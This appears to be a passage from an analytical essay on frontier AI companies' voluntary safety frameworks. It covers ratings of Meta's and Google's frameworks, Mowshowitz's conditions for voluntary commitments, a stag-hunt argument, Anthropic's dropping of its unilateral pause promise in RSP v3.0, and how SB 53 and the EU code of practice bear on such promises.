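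Surprisingly, Meta scores one point higher than Google DeepMind. The researchers credit Meta with describing how a catastrophe might happen and which outcomes it wants to prevent. No company scored higher than Meta's 50% for its promise to halt development, even though the researchers marked it down for the "uniquely enable" condition. Google lost points for discretionary wording. However, the researchers scored version 3.0 of Google's framework, from later in 2025, and say that some of its changes lowered the marks, so the one-point gap is weak evidence about the version that Mowshowitz reviewed. xAI's score is also for a later text.

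Other assessors side with him. A panel for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) gave Google DeepMind a C+ for its safety framework and Meta a D+. SaferAI's researchers say such differences arise because other assessments consider broader evidence, such as published safety research, while theirs covers only what a company commits to in its framework. They also say they score whether a commitment is present, not whether it is any good. A company can therefore score well with a clear threshold that is far too high. Mowshowitz criticised Meta mainly because its thresholds would rarely apply and he did not trust it to honour the spirit of its own document, and SaferAI's method can hardly detect either problem.

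The scores are low partly because the researchers chose a deliberately demanding standard, and partly because AI companies have had only a few years to develop practices that took aviation decades. To allow for this, the researchers also calculated what a company would score if it copied the best answer to each criterion from any of the twelve. It would score 54%, three times the median. For governance alone it would score 75%, against a median of 20%, and most of what the companies lacked there, such as a risk officer, an internal auditor or a risk committee on the board, is routine in banking. The companies could therefore have had much better governance by the Paris summit without inventing anything. For analysing risks and setting limits, however, the best answers combined would score only 39%, and the researchers suspect that some of the methods a good framework would need do not exist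 yet.

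## Can better wording make a voluntary promise hold?

Mowshowitz did not expect careful drafting to restrain a company looking for loopholes. In his February 2025 review of Meta's and Google's frameworks, he wrote that such documents aren't worth much if a company only wants to satisfy their technical requirements. Nobody designed them to withstand "adversarial compliance", in which a company settles every doubtful judgment in its own favour, and he doubted that anyone could. They work only if the people applying them want to be safe, and he thought Anthropic had a huge advantage in that respect.

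Yet in the same review Mowshowitz asked for stricter rules. He wanted Google to keep a fixed interval between tests, and he faulted Meta for having no set procedure for loosening its framework. This looks inconsistent, because the details should hardly matter if wording cannot bind a bad company and is unnecessary for a good one.

Mowshowitz's explanation of what frameworks are for mostly resolves the tension. He argued that a company should define its precautions in advance because it will be easy to justify pushing ahead when the time comes. The rule is for a company that means well now but will be under pressure later, with a finished model, a rival about to launch and an ambiguous test result. A fixed rule can't stop that company from pushing ahead, but to do so the company would have to break or rewrite the rule where others can see.

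### Four conditions

In *The Paris AI Anti-Safety Summit*, written a week after that review, Mowshowitz listed four conditions that he said are all necessary for voluntary commitments to make sense. There must be few relevant actors, and others must be able to hold them responsible. The actors must be willing to cooperate. Outsiders must be able to see what they are doing. Someone must be able and willing to intervene in time if a company goes back on its word or events get out of hand.

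He thought the first condition was more or less met. On the second, he thought Meta had made it very clear that it would not cooperate, which was a serious problem if Meta still counted as a frontier laboratory. The third was not met because SB 1047 had not become law and President Trump had revoked the Biden administration's executive order on AI, so the public lacked even basic transparency. He had "less than no faith" in the fourth.

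Mowshowitz was responding to Peter Wildeford, a forecaster and AI policy researcher, who saw advantages in voluntary commitments but also reasons for pessimism. Wildeford warned that companies can use them for "safety washing" and later backtrack. Mowshowitz's example was Google, which had given up its pledge not to work on AI for weapons. Wildeford also thought that AI might be moving too fast for voluntary commitments, and that high stakes leave few chances to learn from mistakes. Mowshowitz agreed with both points. He trusts voluntary commitments and liability law only while people can still correct errors after they happen.

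The best evidence for the advantages came a year later, when Anthropic (2026) reviewed what its own policy had achieved. The company had built better filters against requests for help with chemical and biological weapons because the policy barred it from launching certain models without them. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar policies within months, and lawmakers later drew on the same ideas. Anthropic is judging itself, but the dates of the other companies' frameworks support at least part of its account.

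Wildeford wrote that companies fall prey to a prisoner's dilemma. Mowshowitz disagreed on this point and repeated his view that the situation is a stag hunt. An example with invented numbers helps show why the difference matters for whether a promise can hold.

Suppose two developers each choose between racing and holding back for safety. Racing is worth 2 to a developer whatever the other does. Holding back is worth 3 if the other also holds back, and 0 if the other races. In this game, called a stag hunt, a developer does best by holding back if it thinks the chance that the other will do so is above two-thirds. Now suppose that racing against a developer that holds back is worth 4 instead of 2. The game becomes a prisoner's dilemma, in which racing is worth more whatever the other developer does. A believable promise to hold back can be enough by itself in the stag hunt, but in the prisoner's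 dilemma a promise is worthless without a penalty for breaking it.

The same numbers show why Mowshowitz wanted few actors and a clear view of them. If there are five developers and all must hold back for any to benefit, each needs to be about 90% sure of each of the other four (assuming they decide independently). Doubt about a single rival can end the cooperation, even if the doubt is mistaken. Mowshowitz thought something like this had just happened with DeepSeek. He believed the Chinese company had not fully caught up with the leading American laboratories, but that people had panicked, decided that someone was defecting and concluded that cooperation was over.

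Mowshowitz called this a stag hunt without arguing for it, but whether it is one probably depends on the company. A company that believes a race could end in disaster for everyone, including itself, has little to gain from cheating careful rivals, while one that doubts the danger and expects a fortune from being first is in a prisoner's dilemma.

### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Good faith isn't enough to make a voluntary promise hold. Judged by good faith, Anthropic's promise should have been the safest, but the company gave it up in version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February. Anthropic had described earlier versions as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risks acceptable. The new version separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors, such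 as keeping its existing protections against chemical and biological misuse, from what it thinks the whole industry should do, which includes much stronger security. Anthropic writes of these industry-wide recommendations that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally."

Anthropic still promises to delay development in two situations. In one, it has or will soon have a model that could compress two years of AI progress into one, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. In the other, it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the catastrophic risks, in which case it will match their safety measures before continuing. Mowshowitz pointed out that this leaves out the most likely situation, in which Anthropic has no significant lead over a strong competitor with worse safety measures.

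In item IV, as published by the UK and Republic of Korea governments, the promise to halt has no exception for what competitors do. The text lets companies change their approach if they publicly explain why, as Anthropic did. But that clause concerns how companies meet the commitments, and it would be odd if it let them drop the most important one. In July 2026, Anthropic still listed the Seoul commitments among those it was meeting or working towards.

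A company could reconcile the two by setting its threshold according to how much risk it adds to what its rivals already pose, since the Seoul text lets companies define thresholds by any "relevant risk factors". If a rival has an equally dangerous model, the added risk is small, so the company stays below its threshold and item IV never applies. Anthropic has not made this argument about the Seoul text, but its new policy lets it justify going ahead partly on these grounds. Its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees with no financial stake in the company, must then approve the risk report.

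Anthropic's main reason for the change was that pausing alone could leave the world less safe. If it stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and Anthropic would no longer be able to do safety research at the frontier. The company admitted that this situation had not yet arisen. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, said it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead."

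Anthropic also found its thresholds much harder to apply than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but passing did not show that the risk was high either. The company supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were still ambiguous. Such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they end. Some of the security Anthropic would eventually need against the most capable state hackers was also beyond what any company could achieve alone.

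In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (2026), Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund of the research organisation GovAI describe how the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because crossing one could mean very expensive safeguards or even a pause. A stricter promise can therefore make a company's risk assessments less honest.

The argument against pausing has some merit, since a pause by one of several equal competitors might well achieve little. It is weaker for a company in the lead, and Mowshowitz thought Anthropic arguably was in the lead by then. Williams and Freund add that a pause would have credibly signaled that the danger was serious, and might have moved others to act. They think a company that blames a collective action problem ought to campaign harder for the regulation that would solve it.

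Mowshowitz responded on 1 April 2026 in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3: A Matter of Trust*. He thanked Anthropic for announcing the change before it had to break the old policy, and did not think it should pause just because it had once said it would. But he insisted that it had broken promises people had relied on, and that it should face consequences for that even if the decision was right. "The experiment is over," he wrote of Anthropic's attempt to restrain itself. He has promised to say publicly that he was wrong if the company ever makes a real sacrifice by pausing for a long time.

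People disagree about how firm the old promise was. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on the new version, argues in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic could always revise the policy and had specifically warned that it might do so if other developers did not follow. He concedes that people could easily get the impression that the company was making a commitment it could not later revise. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, supported Mowshowitz's account, saying that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the commitment was binding in this way. Drake Thomas, who works at Anthropic, agreed that much of the first version and many employees' statements had sounded far firmer than the new policy, and called this poor judgment.

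The escape clause had also become broader. In 2023 it covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor scaling up so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent. Williams and Freund note that the second version extended it to any rival nearing a threshold without equivalent safeguards. Mowshowitz still saw a big difference between that and version 3.0, which allows Anthropic to be the first to cross a threshold.

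Williams and Freund were more forgiving than he was. They disliked the change at first, but came to prefer it to pausing and falling behind, or to keeping the promise and invoking the escape clause when it mattered. Anthropic had not lowered any existing protection, and it had promised to publish a risk report every three to six months, covering some models it uses only internally. But they worried that other companies would copy the weaker promises without the extra transparency.

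In his second post, *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3: Dive Into The Details* (2026), Mowshowitz wrote that he would take the word "commitment" seriously again if Anthropic had to follow a slower and clear procedure to change one. Anthropic already had a formal process for changing its policy, which he had found missing at Meta, and its board approved the change. But that process did not impose a delay. A rule that no weakening takes effect for six months, for example, would have given employees, rivals and governments time to react, though a determined board could presumably repeal that rule too.

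The old wording was at least specific enough that Anthropic had to abandon it in public, under headlines about a broken pledge. That is less likely to happen again under the new wording, which requires a "strong argument" that a model is safe. Mowshowitz asked who decides whether an argument is strong. For Anthropic's own models, its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer decide. Mowshowitz thought a company could always convince itself if the release mattered enough. He also complained that nothing in the new version ensures that Anthropic stays physically able to pause, which is close to the gap he had found in the Seoul text.

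On 2 April Anthropic clarified that it could still pause whenever it saw fit. Later that month it gave the trust the power to request outside reviews of its risk reports and approve the reviewers. The executives therefore no longer have sole control over who checks their reasoning, though this does not restore the promise.

### Meta's second version

Meta replaced a poor framework with a better-worded one in April 2026. *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) announced the new version, which Meta called "significantly updated and more rigorous." Mowshowitz had mainly objected to the old test of whether a model would "uniquely enable" an attack. The thresholds in the new *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* depend instead on whether a model would "substantially contribute" to one. This makes it harder for Meta to excuse a dangerous model by pointing to a competitor's equally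 dangerous one.

Meta applied the new framework to its model Muse Spark. The *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* covers loss of control as well as chemical, biological and cyber risks, and Meta judged the remaining risks acceptable. The Next Web's *Meta's Muse Spark is here* (2026) reported that Meta had kept the model closed, unlike its earlier Llama models. Keeping it closed may have done more for safety than the new wording, because Meta can still withdraw the model.

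But Meta still decides whether a risk is acceptable. The review panel whose findings Axios reported in July counted Meta among the developers that had weakened or dropped a promise to stop. A company can tighten its definition of danger while promising less about what it will do when it finds some.

### What the law adds

Since the Paris summit, published frameworks have become partly a legal requirement. Anthropic names three sets of rules that now require them: California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the code of practice under the European Union's AI Act. Governor Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025, a year after he vetoed SB 1047.

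SB 53 leaves the content of a framework largely to the company, but requires a large developer to follow the framework it publishes. If the developer changes the framework materially, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The Attorney General can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for a violation. This penalty is small for a company of this size, and much less than SB 1047 would have allowed, but it makes breaking the promise an offence. Williams and Freund note that the law also requires quarterly reports on catastrophic risk.

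SB 53 helps most with Mowshowitz's third condition, that outsiders can see what companies do, and a little with the fourth. It does less to close the gaps he found in the Seoul text. Developers must describe how they secure unreleased model weights, but the law sets no security standard. Companies still choose their own thresholds, and SB 53 doesn't require them to be able to shut a model down, as SB 1047 would have. It does cover companies' internal use of their models, which he thought the Seoul commitments neglected.

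The European code comes closer to item IV. The safety and security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) covers providers of models with "systemic risk", the most capable class under the AI Act. Signatories commit to specifying which risks they would accept and to deciding on that basis whether to go ahead with developing, selling or using a model. They write the criteria themselves, as in Seoul. Signing is voluntary, but the code spells out duties that are mandatory under the AI Act.

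A law that enforces a company's own promises also gives it a reason to promise less, or to move its promises to a document the law doesn't cover. Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework, published in December 2025, is meant to meet SB 53 and other legal requirements, while its Responsible Scaling Policy remains voluntary. Mowshowitz wondered whether Anthropic had called its new safety targets "public goals" rather than commitments to avoid violating SB 53 or the RAISE Act. But the compliance framework is broader in one respect, because it covers nuclear, radiological and cyber risks, which Mowshowitz complained that version 3.0 of the scaling policy had dropped.

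By August 2026 Mowshowitz was considering measures beyond published frameworks. In *Pick Your Poison* (2026), an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, he opposed laws that dictate how companies train their models, arguing that governments are too slow to undo a bad requirement. He preferred strict liability, which would hold a developer responsible, however careful it had been, if its AI did something that would be a crime if a person did it intentionally. As an easy first step, he proposed an antitrust waiver so that laboratories could test each other's models and make safety agreements without their lawyers vetoing them.

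The waiver suits a stag hunt because companies that can inspect each other have less need to guess who is holding back. Liability is harder to reconcile with what Mowshowitz wrote in 2025. It makes a developer pay after the harm is done, and he had trusted it only while errors could still be corrected.
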